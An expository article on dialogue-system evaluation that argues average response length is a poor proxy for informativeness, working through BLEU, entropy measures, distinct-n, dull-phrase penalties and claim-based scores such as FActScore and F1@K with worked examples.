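# Why response length is a weak proxy for informativeness in dialogue evaluation

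## Why evaluators began to count words

Average response length is the mean number of words, tokens or characters per turn produced by a dialogue system, a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Since 2016, a number of research papers have reported it as evidence of informativeness, which is how much a response tells the user that is relevant, true and not already known from the conversation. A computer can count words instantly, but deciding how much a response tells a particular user takes judgement. Length is therefore a proxy, an easily measured quantity that papers report in place of the one that matters.

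### One message, many good responses

When a dialogue system has a definite job, such as booking train tickets, an evaluator can check whether the user ends up with a ticket. Open-domain systems chat about whatever the user brings up, so no outcome marks the conversation as a success. In the mid-2010s researchers trained these systems on large collections of human conversation from Twitter, a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, or the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. Each conversation included what a person said next (the reference response), so the obvious test was to compare the system's response with it. BLEU, a score that dialogue researchers adopted from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share.

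Word-overlap scores such as BLEU compare a response with a reference response, but one context allows many good responses. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight and John suggests a film. The reference response turns down the film and asks for something active. A response that welcomed the idea and mentioned a new film about Turing would be just as sensible, but its BLEU score would be zero. In the study, 25 volunteers rated responses on a five-point scale, and the overlap scores correlated only weakly with their ratings on Twitter and not at all on the Ubuntu channel. The volunteers rated how fitting a response was, not how informative, so the study discredited one kind of automatic score but did not provide a measure of informativeness.

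*Sequence to Backward and Forward Sequences* (Mou, Song and colleagues, 2016) reports the same problem with human replies. Mou and colleagues asked two volunteers to reply to about fifty messages and scored the replies as if a system had written them. One volunteer got 1.69 on the four-word version of BLEU, slightly less than another group had reported for an automatic system, though on different data and in a different language. The other volunteer shared no pair of consecutive words with the references and so scored zero on the two-word version. The team therefore dropped BLEU and used measures that need no reference response, including length.

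Researchers still use overlap scores despite the criticism. *Emotional Support with LLM-based Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2025), for example, uses BLEU and two related metrics, METEOR and ROUGE-L, to score responses to people in distress.

### Dull responses

The neural systems of 2015 and 2016 also tended to give safe, commonplace responses such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed this in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Such a response fits almost any context but conveys little information. Mou and colleagues called it the "universal reply" and gave the single word "something" as one example.

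Dialogue systems gave generic responses partly because of how they chose what to say. Training taught a network to assign high probability to the responses people had given, and in use the system looked for the most probable response. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points to the frequency of generic responses in the training data and the sparsity of specific ones. Suppose people answer a thousand similar questions, thirty times with "I don't know" and 970 times with a different answer specific to the question. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives "I don't know" a probability of 3 per cent and each specific answer about 0.1 per cent. Although the specific answers together have 97 per cent of the probability, the most probable single response is "I don't know", so a system that always picks the most probable response will give that answer to question after question.

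The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, each below one, so every added word lowers the product. Most systems looked for a probable response with beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial responses at each step. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) notes that beam search tends to produce short responses that do not match the lengths of the human ones in the training data. Responses were thus often both dull and short, which gave evaluators some reason to treat brevity as a sign of dullness.

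Brevity does not fully explain why dialogue models favour replies such as "I don't know." In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) trained a model on about 80,000 turns of everyday English conversation and compared its score for "I don't know." with its score for the real response to the same message. They adjusted the scores for length, which removes the advantage of being short, and used messages the model had already seen in training. "I don't know." still scored higher 71.5 per cent of the time. Better training settings brought the figure below 5 per cent, so the problem was fixable, at least on that measure. Khayrallah and Sedoc describe it as a breach of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, a rule of cooperative conversation under which speakers should be informative. Speakers can also break the maxim by giving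 too much information, so it gives little support for treating longer responses as better.

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed was to look for the response with the highest mutual information with the message, that is, the response most closely tied to that message in particular. For a message X and a response Y the quantity is log [p(X,Y) / (p(X) p(Y))], which simplifies to log p(Y|X) − log p(Y). The first term is the old criterion, and the second takes away whatever a response owes to being common everywhere, which is where "I don't know" loses its lead. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) gives the rule in the form that a system can apply to a list of candidate responses:

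score(Y) = log p(Y|X) − λ log p(Y) + γ|Y|

Here |Y| is the length of the candidate, and λ and γ are weights that the researcher sets. When γ is above zero, each extra word adds the same amount to the score, whatever the word is. Word count was therefore used to reduce dull responses before any of the papers below used it to evaluate the result.

### Computing the average

To compute average response length, an evaluator runs the system on every context in a test set, which is a collection of conversations held back from training, counts the units in each response, adds up the counts and divides by the number of responses:

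average response length = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_N|) / N

where |r₁| is the length of the first response and N is the number of responses. Mou and colleagues averaged over all 27,871 messages in their test set.

The measured length of a response depends on the unit. "I don't know." has three words and thirteen characters. It has five tokens if the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces (tokens) that a model processes, splits the contraction and keeps the full stop. Mou and colleagues counted Chinese characters because their system wrote character by character, so a length of nine in their paper is barely comparable to a length of nine in a paper on English. Even two papers on English can report different lengths for the same response if their tokenizers treat punctuation differently.

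A mean also hides how much response lengths vary. Four responses of ten words each average ten words, and so do three of two words and one of thirty-four. *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (Wang, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean of 75.23 words for one of its models with a standard deviation of 114.40, which can only happen if a few responses are far longer than the rest. The mean also depends on which responses are included. Wang and colleagues first excluded every exchange in which one of their two models had produced no English words (strings of question marks, for instance), which left 177 of 308 exchanges.

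### What authors took length to stand for

In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) computed average response length to show that their new system's responses "contain more information content" than those of competing systems. They also reported entropy, which reflects how rare the words are. Unlike its predecessor, the new system drew a random value once per response, before writing any words. The researchers hoped this value would determine higher-level features such as topic or sentiment.

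The human study by Serban and colleagues helps explain why they also reported length and entropy. Crowd workers saw a Twitter conversation and two candidate responses and chose the more appropriate one. When the conversations were short, the workers preferred a plain baseline network to the new system, by 42.5 per cent to 32.3, with the rest undecided. Serban and colleagues attributed this to dull responses, which people rate as appropriate because they are reasonable in many contexts, while a longer response has more room for small mistakes. Length and entropy were meant to credit the new system for a quality that the workers were not asked to judge.

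That is a fair complaint about the study, but it supports counting words only if dull responses are reliably shorter. An example in the same paper suggests otherwise. In a conversation about whether to buy an iPad, the predecessor system gave a fourteen-word answer, "i don't know what to do with it. i don't know what to do." The new system used eleven words to agree with the other speaker and say that it was going to buy a new one.

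Mou and colleagues took the measure from Serban and colleagues, whom they cite, and described it more broadly, as an objective, surface metric that "reflects the substance" of a reply. They gave no argument for this, and the system that their volunteers preferred wrote the shorter replies. Length is objective in the sense that two people who count the words in the same reply will agree, but their agreement doesn't show that length reflects substance.

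*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* more cautiously suggests that longer responses "may" provide more information and be less dull if they are of high quality, and gives this as a reason for trying a minimum length. The paper also mentions a motive for keeping responses brief, which is that a bot is then less likely to expose its failings to human evaluators.

Wang and colleagues wanted a chatbot for people caring for a relative with dementia, and they also used the number of words in a response to indicate how much information it shared. Drawing on theories of conversation, they argued that too little information gives the other person nothing to build on and too much overloads them, so their target was the length of the therapists' own responses, which averaged 14.05 words. The language model GPT-2 averaged 75.23 words as released and 18.44 after further training on therapy transcripts.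 The second version was better by this standard, but would have ranked below the first if longer responses were considered better.

Even with a sensible target, word count looks like a doubtful measure of information in this study. One caregiver talked about growing close to her brother while they looked after their mother. The therapist answered, "That's great." GPT-2 as released produced a long passage about a promise to guide somebody called Jamy, broken up by question marks and phrases in capitals. Judged by word count, that passage is highly informative, but the caregiver would have learned nothing from it.

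*DIFFUSEMP* (2023) is the clearest case of treating longer responses as better. Its system was meant to answer people's accounts of their feelings with something better than a stock "I'm sorry to hear that", so dull responses were still the problem in 2023. The results table marks average length, in tokens, with an upward arrow, the usual sign that a higher figure is better. Bi, Shen and colleagues explain that very short text often fails to convey good content and that shorter texts usually contain less information, and they cite a 2016 paper by Singh and Jin on ranking summaries for the measure.

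That explanation does not fully justify the arrow, for two reasons. First, a warning about very short responses supports only a minimum length, but the arrow counts any increase as an improvement, whether from three tokens to six or from thirty to sixty. Second, a longer summary can draw on more of the document it condenses, but a turn in a conversation has no such document behind it. Bi and colleagues list length separately from informativeness, which they measure by how varied the wording is. They divide the informativeness score by the total number of tokens to avoid favouring long sentences, yet the next measure in the same appendix rewards length.

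Varied wording is also a flawed proxy for informativeness, as Zhang, Galley and colleagues pointed out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018). A system that rotates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse but uninformative. They wrote that informativeness is "not easily measurable using automatic metrics" and used human judges instead. For 600 messages, seven judges saw the outputs of two systems side by side and ranked them for informativeness and, separately, for relevance. The relevance ranking served as a check on informativeness but couldn't replace it, since "Sure" can be relevant and still tell the user very little.

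Human judgement is much closer to informativeness than a word count is, but it is expensive. Seven judges comparing two systems on 600 messages make 4,200 judgements for a single criterion, and the differences they find can be slight. The judges found Zhang and colleagues' best system more informative than an earlier one based on mutual information by 51.6 per cent to 48.4. A research group that changes its system every week cannot easily pay for this each time, but it can always count words.

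### Length in papers from 2026

Length still appears as a proxy for informativeness, but recent papers treat it more cautiously. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much information people gain in deliberative discussions, lists utterance length in tokens among its "informativeness-related proxy" features, but as a candidate to test in a correlation analysis. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reports the length of responses in words separately from the information in them. It measures information by having a language model count the smallest factual units in the text, so an apology adds nothing to the count, however long it is.

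Human ratings also remain in use. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a survey of systems for emotional support, lists informativeness among its human measures, phrased as the question of which bot's response was more "varied, detailed, and informative". Detail takes words, so a rater who follows that wording may favour the longer response even if nobody counts words. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) seems to guard against this. It defines informativeness as contributing meaningful content instead of only a generic reaction, and it instructs the evaluator not to choose a response merely because it is longer.

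## How length and information are related

The best argument for reporting average response length is that a very short response cannot say much. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, makes this precise by measuring information in bits. One bit is what a listener learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, a message that the listener expected with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A message with probability 1/8 carries three bits, and a message the listener was certain to hear carries none.

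### What length guarantees

Suppose a system writes responses of n words from a vocabulary of V words. It has V choices for each word, so it can write at most Vⁿ different responses. The listener is least able to guess the response when all of these are equally likely, and each one then carries log₂ Vⁿ bits. This gives a ceiling:

average information per response ≤ n × log₂ V

For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, log₂ V is about 14.3, so ten-word responses can average at most about 143 bits and three-word responses about 43. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) relies on the same limit for current language models, whose uncertainty about the next token cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible tokens.

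Real conversation carries far less information than the ceiling allows. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the previous 128 tokens in a large collection of recorded English conversations. The words carried 4.04 bits each on average, and more than a tenth of them carried less than half a bit. At the average rate, ten words carry about 40 bits, while the ceiling for five words is 71 bits. A five-word response can therefore carry more information than a typical ten-word response, and an evaluator cannot determine from the ceiling alone which of the two is more informative.

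Length would be a much better guide to informativeness if every word added about the same amount of information. Under this assumption, *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026), a study of formulas that estimate how hard a text is to read, gives the expected information in a sentence of L words as H × L − log P(L), where H is the average information per word and P(L) is the probability that a sentence has that length. The second term is larger for less common lengths. It is smallest near 11 words, the most common length, and is as large for a one-word sentence as for a thirty-word one. Going from one word to two still raises the total by about 10 bits, because the second word adds far more information than the length term loses. Word count would then be close to a perfect proxy, as long as every system had the same H.

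### Length times density

Systems do not all have the same H, however. The relation that holds in every case is

information = length × information density

where density is information per word. If one system's responses are 20 per cent longer than another's, they carry more information unless the other system's are more than 20 per cent denser. An evaluator who ranks systems by length alone is assuming that their densities are too similar to overturn the order.

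Serban and colleagues, whose 2016 paper introduced length as evidence of information content, also published the figures needed to check this assumption. They measured density as word entropy, which Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, define for a response U as

word entropy = −(1/|U|) × Σ log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over the words in the response, |U| is their number, and p(w) is the frequency of the word w in the training data. A word that makes up one in 16 of the training words counts for 4 bits, and a word that makes up one in 1,024 counts for 10. Utterance entropy is the same sum without the division by |U|, so it equals word entropy times length. (The caption to the table by Serban and colleagues prints a different formula, which also multiplies each word's bits by its probability, but the figures fit the definition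 given here.)

VHRED was the new system, and HRED was its predecessor. LSTM, named after a type of neural network, was the plain baseline. The rows marked "People" give the figures for responses people wrote.

| Collection | Source of responses | Words per response | Bits per word | Bits per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | LSTM | 11.21 | 6.75 | 75.61 |
| Twitter | HRED | 11.64 | 6.73 | 78.35 |
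| Twitter | VHRED | 12.29 | 6.88 | 84.56 |
| Twitter | People | 20.57 | 8.10 | 166.57 |
| Ubuntu | LSTM | 4.27 | 6.50 | 27.77 |
| Ubuntu | HRED | 11.05 | 7.53 | 83.16 |
| Ubuntu | VHRED | 9.22 | 7.70 | 71.00 |
| Ubuntu | People | 18.30 | 8.90 | 162.88 |

For VHRED on Twitter, 12.29 × 6.88 = 84.56. In every row, the last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding, so it adds no new information.

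On Twitter, VHRED's responses contain 6.2 more bits of information per response than HRED's. They are 0.65 words longer, which adds 4.4 bits at the two systems' average density of 6.8 bits per word. They also contain 0.15 more bits per word, which adds 1.8 bits over an average length of 12 words. Greater length therefore accounts for only about 70 per cent of the gain, although Serban and colleagues wrote that VHRED's longer responses "translate" into about 6 more bits of information.

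The Ubuntu figures are less favorable to VHRED. HRED's responses there are longer (11.05 words against 9.22) but less dense (7.53 bits per word against 7.70). The extra words add 13.9 bits and the lower density subtracts 1.7, so HRED's total is 12.2 bits higher. To match that total at its own length, VHRED would have needed 9.02 bits per word, which is denser than the human responses. In their discussion, Serban and colleagues cite VHRED's higher density on both collections, but its higher total only on Twitter.

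One of their Ubuntu examples shows that a response with a higher total is not necessarily more helpful. A user with a failing network connection had just rejected the suggestion that a server was down, because Windows still worked. HRED's response was "that's what I thought, but I don't know how to fix it," and VHRED's was "can you ping the router?" HRED's response was twelve words long and VHRED's was five, but only VHRED's gave the user something to try.

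Utterance entropy ranks the three systems in the same order as length on both collections, because the systems differ much more in length than in word entropy. On Twitter, the longest average response exceeds the shortest by 10 per cent, while the highest word entropy exceeds the lowest by 2 per cent. On Ubuntu, the gaps are 159 per cent and 18 per cent. Treating length and utterance entropy as two separate signs of information therefore largely counts length twice. Word entropy adds some information that length does not, and on Twitter it puts LSTM and HRED in the opposite order from length, though they differ by only 0.02 bits.

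Serban and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that higher entropy is desirable, because people's responses had more bits per word than any system's. The human score may be a sensible target for systems below it. But a higher score is not always an improvement, since a random list of rare words would score higher than people do.

### Repeated words and the rest of the conversation

Both entropies score each word separately, so a repeated word counts in full each time. In one of the Ubuntu examples, a user wondered whether 64-bit computing was overrated, and LSTM answered with the word "something" five times. If "something" made up one in 1,024 of the training words, that response would score 50 bits, although repeating the word gave the user no more information. Word entropy would not reveal the repetition either, since the average stays at 10 bits however often the word appears. In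 the human study, workers had to judge a response that consisted of "i'm sure you'll be fine" three times. That response has three times the utterance entropy of the single sentence but the same word entropy.

A language model can correct for this by estimating how probable each word is after everything that came before it. *Information Value* (2023) gives the information in a token as

s(yₜ) = −log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

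where yₜ is the token, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the response, and x is the conversation so far. The mean of these values corresponds to word entropy and their total to utterance entropy. After several repetitions of "something" the model comes to expect another, and each new one adds very little. Context also lowers the score of rare words that the listener could have guessed. "Protein" is fairly rare, but as Bergey and DeDeo point out, it is no great surprise after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy".

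Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022), in *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, measured how repeating a phrase reduces the information it carries, using recordings of British conversation. In one recording, a speaker used the phrase "might not be", which carried 4.73 bits per word. The other speaker used it about 1,600 tokens later, when it carried 4.01, and again 14 tokens after that, when it carried 2.70. A measure based only on word frequencies would have given the phrase the same score all three times. Some of the drop comes from the method, because the researchers' model kept learning from each conversation as it unfolded, but human listeners do this too.

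The choice of context may even decide whether density appears to rise or fall. Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, estimated each word's probability from the earlier words in the same sentence, and found that bits per word rose over the course of a conversation. Giulianelli and colleagues also took the rest of the conversation into account, and found that bits per word fell, most steeply in the first ten turns. The two teams used different language models and recordings, so context may not explain the whole difference. But Xu and Reitter give an equation that shows how both results could be right:

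H(word | conversation, sentence) = H(word | sentence) − I(word; conversation | sentence)

The left side is the information in a word for a listener who remembers the conversation. The first term on the right is its information for a listener who has heard only the current sentence, and the last term is the part that the conversation had already supplied. If the last term grows faster than the first, density rises for the listener who has heard only the current sentence and falls for the one who remembers the conversation. A user reading a chatbot's response normally remembers the conversation, so scores that ignore it will tend to overstate how much the user learns from the response.

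Even with the right context, bits measure surprise, which is only part of informativeness. Bergey and DeDeo imagine a teacher who says "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is" and then "F". The letter is easy to predict, so it carries few bits, but the student badly needs to know it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that more surprising responses are not necessarily more informative. Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, asked crowd workers to rate GPT-2 responses, including on whether they were interesting, meaning that they offered engaging or new information. Overall, the workers' ratings did not correlate with how surprising the responses were. This result covers only one model, from 2019, but it is a reason not to treat bits per word as a score for informativeness.

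### Four ways to add words without informing

Extra words don't inform a user when they are irrelevant, false, already known from the conversation, or a repeat of something the response has already said. Suppose a user says they watched *Pulp Fiction*, mentions that Uma Thurman is in it, and asks when it came out. "It came out in 1994" answers the question. Each addition below would roughly double that response's length.

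| Why the addition fails | Added sentence | Score from word frequencies | Likely score in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | "1994 is the year it came out." | full | low |
| Already known | "Uma Thurman is in it." | full | low |
| Irrelevant | "Cinemas often sell popcorn." | full | high |
| False | "It was John Travolta's first film." | full | high |

An entropy measure that takes account of context gives little weight to repetition and to things the user has already said, because the model can predict those words. It may still score an irrelevant or false remark higher than a good one, because such remarks are often harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy-based measures do not directly capture whether a text is factual. An evaluator who counts claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, can test each one for truth and relevance.

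Words that convey little information may still be useful. Giulianelli and colleagues argue that dialogue systems should keep the kinds of repetition that people use, because they make a system seem more natural and more effective. In the conversations that Bergey and DeDeo studied, a fifth of all turns were single words such as "yeah", after which the listener let the speaker continue. Listeners tended to say these words when the speaker had become predictable, and what the speaker said next was usually less predictable. A "yeah" conveys almost nothing about the subject, but it may help the speaker judge when to move on. Low informativeness is therefore not always a fault, but it is still wrong to report such words as information.

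### How much information a response should contain

Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, from "Logic and Conversation" (1975), speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. His other maxims are Quality, which rules out saying what one believes to be false; Relation, which requires relevance; and Manner, which includes the instruction to be brief. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) applies the maxims to dialogue systems.

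The second part of the maxim undermines the case for length even if every extra word is informative. Suppose a user asks when a shop closes. A response that also gave the shop's telephone number, parking charges and holiday hours for the next year might be accurate, new and related to the question, but the user would have to search it for the closing time. That response would score higher than "six o'clock" on a perfect measure of information, though the user probably wouldn't prefer it.

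Dialogue researchers have paid more attention to the first part. Galetzka and colleagues propose two tests of informativeness. The first compares the probability of a response in its own conversation with its probability in random other conversations. If the two are about equal, the response is generic. The second checks whether the response repeats something from the conversation, as when a person says that *Pulp Fiction* was released in 1994 and the system asks whether they knew it was released in 1994. Both tests detect responses that give too little information, but neither would detect one that gave too much.

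People adjust how much they say to what their partner already knows. Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2021), in *Is Information Density Uniform in Task-Oriented Dialogues?*, studied a game in which two players exchange written messages to find out which photographs they have in common. The same photographs recur over five rounds. One was first "Man eating slice of pizza", later "last one for me is guy with pizza", then "pizza eater" and finally just "pizza". One word was enough by the end because the players had settled on what to call the picture. Across the whole collection, messages about the same photograph tended to get shorter while their information density, adjusted for length, tended to rise. The tendency was modest, and in the pizza example density rose only until the last message. Still, judged by average length, the later messages would have seemed less informative, when the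 players had in fact become more efficient.

### Whether longer responses are less dense

Among human speakers, information per word does not seem to fall as sentences get longer, and it would have to fall steeply for longer responses to carry less information in total. Xu and Reitter found that longer sentences carried slightly more bits per word. The correlation with length was 0.258 in a collection of American telephone calls and 0.088 in British conversations, so length accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in bits per word in the calls and less than 1 per cent in the conversations. This supports using length as a proxy, and it agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding, in their work on why judges favour longer responses, that information rises with word count. But Xu and Reitter's figures ignore the earlier conversation, so they count a point as new information even when the speaker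 is repeating it at length.

Researchers who study information density usually treat its link with length as a problem to correct for. Keller found in 2004 that the apparent rise in sentence entropy through a text was partly an artefact of sentence length, which also changes with position. Xu and Reitter therefore divided each sentence's bits per word by the average for all sentences of the same length. A score of 1.1 means a sentence is 10 per cent denser than average for its length. An evaluator could do the same with responses, provided there are enough of each length to give a stable average.

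Cheng and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on density and length in language models. They tested three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a fine-tuned version trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model responded 100 times to each of 100 prompts per task, so the researchers could compare the entropy per token of a model's longer and shorter responses to the same prompt.

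In the base models, longer responses tended to have less entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with correlations as low as −0.41. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12, and after fine-tuning it was positive in nine of them, reaching 0.61 for Qwen on coding. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer responses from fine-tuned models generally stay informative, while those from base models become redundant.

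The measurements support a narrower conclusion because entropy per token, as Cheng and colleagues compute it, is the model's uncertainty about what to write next. A model that always gives the same correct answer to a mathematics problem has an entropy of zero, though that answer may be exactly what the user needs, while a model that is equally likely to give any of ten wrong dates has a higher entropy. None of the four tasks was conversation, so the results also may not carry over to dialogue systems.

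Their results for stories also show that a pattern within one system is a poor guide to comparisons between systems. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's total entropy per story by 29 per cent. The published figures imply that its average story more than tripled in length, from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, while entropy per token fell from 3.0 bits to 1.15. Qwen's stories grew by more than half, from about 350 tokens to about 550, but their total entropy rose by only 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Yet among the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses to a given prompt, longer stories tended to have slightly more entropy per token. An evaluator who looked only at that model would conclude that longer stories were denser, and would be wrong to apply that rule when comparing it with the base model.

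## Measuring the information in a response directly

Several measures track informativeness more closely than word count does. They range from a few lines of code to dozens of language model calls per response. To compare them, suppose a user asks when a pharmacy closes and whether they can collect a prescription for their mother. The pharmacy closes at six, does not open on Sundays, and lets relatives collect a prescription if they bring the patient's ID. The user needs three facts: when the pharmacy closes, that relatives can collect a prescription, and that they must bring the patient's ID.

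A user asks when a pharmacy closes and whether they can collect their mother's prescription. One system answers in 10 words: "It closes at six. Yes, if you bring her ID." Another takes 50: "Thank you for your question. The pharmacy closes at six. Yes, you may collect a prescription for your mother. We are always happy to help. The pharmacy is also open on Sundays. Please remember that the pharmacy closes at six. Do let us know if you have any other questions." Judged by length, the second response is five times as informative as the first, even though it leaves out the ID requirement, gives the closing time twice and is wrong about Sundays.

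### Varied wording

Distinct-n is the most widely used of the cheap measures. It comes from Li and colleagues, who also proposed the mutual-information remedy for dull responses:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

For distinct-1, the sequences are single words. The short pharmacy response never repeats a word, so it scores 1. The long one has 39 different words out of 50, so it scores 0.78.

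The better response scores higher here, but partly because it is shorter. Every extra word increases the total word count but increases the number of different words only if it is new, so the score tends to fall as a text gets longer. Psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech found decades ago that children scored lower the more they said. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same decline in dialogue data and proposed dividing the number of different words by the number expected in a text of that length.

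Suppose every word in a vocabulary of V words is equally likely. A given word is then missing from a text of C words with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. If N is the number of different words the text really contains, the corrected score is

Expectation-Adjusted Distinct = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Liu and colleagues set V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. At that size, a 50-word text should contain 49.96 different words, so the correction does almost nothing for a single response, and the long pharmacy response still scores 0.78. The correction matters when an evaluator pools a whole test set, as papers normally do when they report distinct-n. On about 5,800 test responses from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, it roughly doubles the score of the system with the shortest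 responses (8.29 words on average) and multiplies the score of the system with the longest (11.30 words) by 2.4. Two other systems, averaging 8.67 and 9.93 words, had tied on distinct-1 at 2.35 per cent. After the correction, the system with the longer responses led by 5.23 to 4.80, and human raters also found it more diverse.

Across ten systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with the raters' scores from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on a collection of film subtitles, but ten systems is a small sample. The instructions also told raters that new words are harder to add to a longer sentence, so the raters were allowing for length much as the formula does. They were also judging diversity, not informativeness. Neither the corrected score nor word entropy, the other simple measure, accounts for whether a response is true. The long pharmacy response would get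 exactly the same score if the pharmacy really did open on Sundays.

### Dull phrases

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2018), in *Augmenting Neural Response Generation with Context-Aware Topical Attention*, dealt with dull responses by listing them. Their score was the distance in meaning between a response and the conversation, so lower was better. The trouble was that phrases such as "i'm not sure" are close in meaning to a great many messages and so score well. The team compiled 60 dull responses by hand and multiplied the distance by a penalty:

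P = 1 + log [(2 + L′) / (2 + L″)]

Here L′ is the length of the response without punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and L″ is the length after the dull parts are also removed. A response with no dull parts has a penalty of 1, which leaves the distance unchanged.

The penalty favors wordy systems because it depends on length. If the dull part contributes d words, the fraction equals 1 + d/(2 + L″), which shrinks as the rest of the response grows. With natural logarithms, a dull phrase that contributes one word has a penalty of 1.41 by itself but only 1.08 alongside ten other words. Those ten words can be about anything, as long as they are neither stop words nor on the list.

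Neither pharmacy response contains a phrase like "i'm not sure", so both have a penalty of 1. The pleasantries in the long response are a newer kind of dull phrase, and an evaluator would have to add them to the list. If the first, fourth and last sentences of that response are added, then L′ = 26 and L″ = 17 with a common set of stop words, and the penalty rises to 1.39.

The evidence for the score as a whole is mixed. Dziri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.341 with human ratings, which is negative as expected because the score is a distance. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) applied the same score to responses from three systems in 50 conversations and collected ratings in four formats, with 40 workers for each. The correlations ran from −0.13 to 0.01. These workers rated coherence, whereas the top grade in the earlier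 study also required a response to be interesting, so the two tests were not quite the same. Still, the score is hard to recommend after such weak results in the second study, and neither study measured the effect of the penalty separately.

### Splitting a response into claims

Claim counting deals with what a response says instead of how it is worded. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into claims, which the study calls atomic facts, and other annotators checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is precision, the share of claims that the source supports:

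precision = supported claims / all claims

The team chose claims over sentences because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

The same study published the figures needed to work out claims per word, a measure of information density:

| System | Words per response | Claims per response | Claims per 100 words | Precision | Supported claims per 100 words (approx.) |
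|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 110.6 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 42.5% | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 154.5 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 58.3% | 13 |
| PerplexityAI | 151.0 | 40.8 | 27.0 | 71.5% | 19 |

These systems date from 2023, but they show that length can hide differences in how much information a response contains and how accurate it is. ChatGPT wrote the longest biographies, but PerplexityAI, which could search the web, made about six more claims in slightly fewer words and got more of them right.

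Human checking cost about $4 per response, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that is cheaper to reproduce. *VERISCORE* (2024) also works for subjects other than biography, because it extracts only verifiable claims and searches for evidence on Google instead of Wikipedia. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE with GPT-5 as its main metric, but VERISCORE is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls: 14 to extract the claims, 23 to search for evidence and 23 to check the results.

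### Why neither precision nor a raw count is enough

A system can get perfect precision by making only one safe claim. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a system which writes fewer facts, or often declines to answer, may score higher. They also found that precision fell towards the end of a response in all three systems, probably because the best-known facts come first and early mistakes lead to later ones. A longer response therefore tends to have lower precision even when its opening is as accurate as a short one's.

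Counting supported claims has the opposite fault, since another claim can raise the count but never lower it. SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, combines precision with recall, which is meant to capture how much of what belongs in the answer is there. For a response with T claims, of which S are supported:

precision: P = S / T

recall: R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

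K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It is zero when S, the number of supported claims, is zero.

As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), which shows how it depends on length. Suppose a system adds one more claim that has probability q of being supported. On average, this raises precision only if q is greater than the current precision, but it raises F1@K if q is greater than *half* the current F1@K. A system with an F1@K of 0.4 would thus gain by adding claims that have a one-in-four chance of being supported, even though such unreliable claims would not help users. Once the response has K supported claims, recall cannot rise, so extra claims help only if they raise precision.

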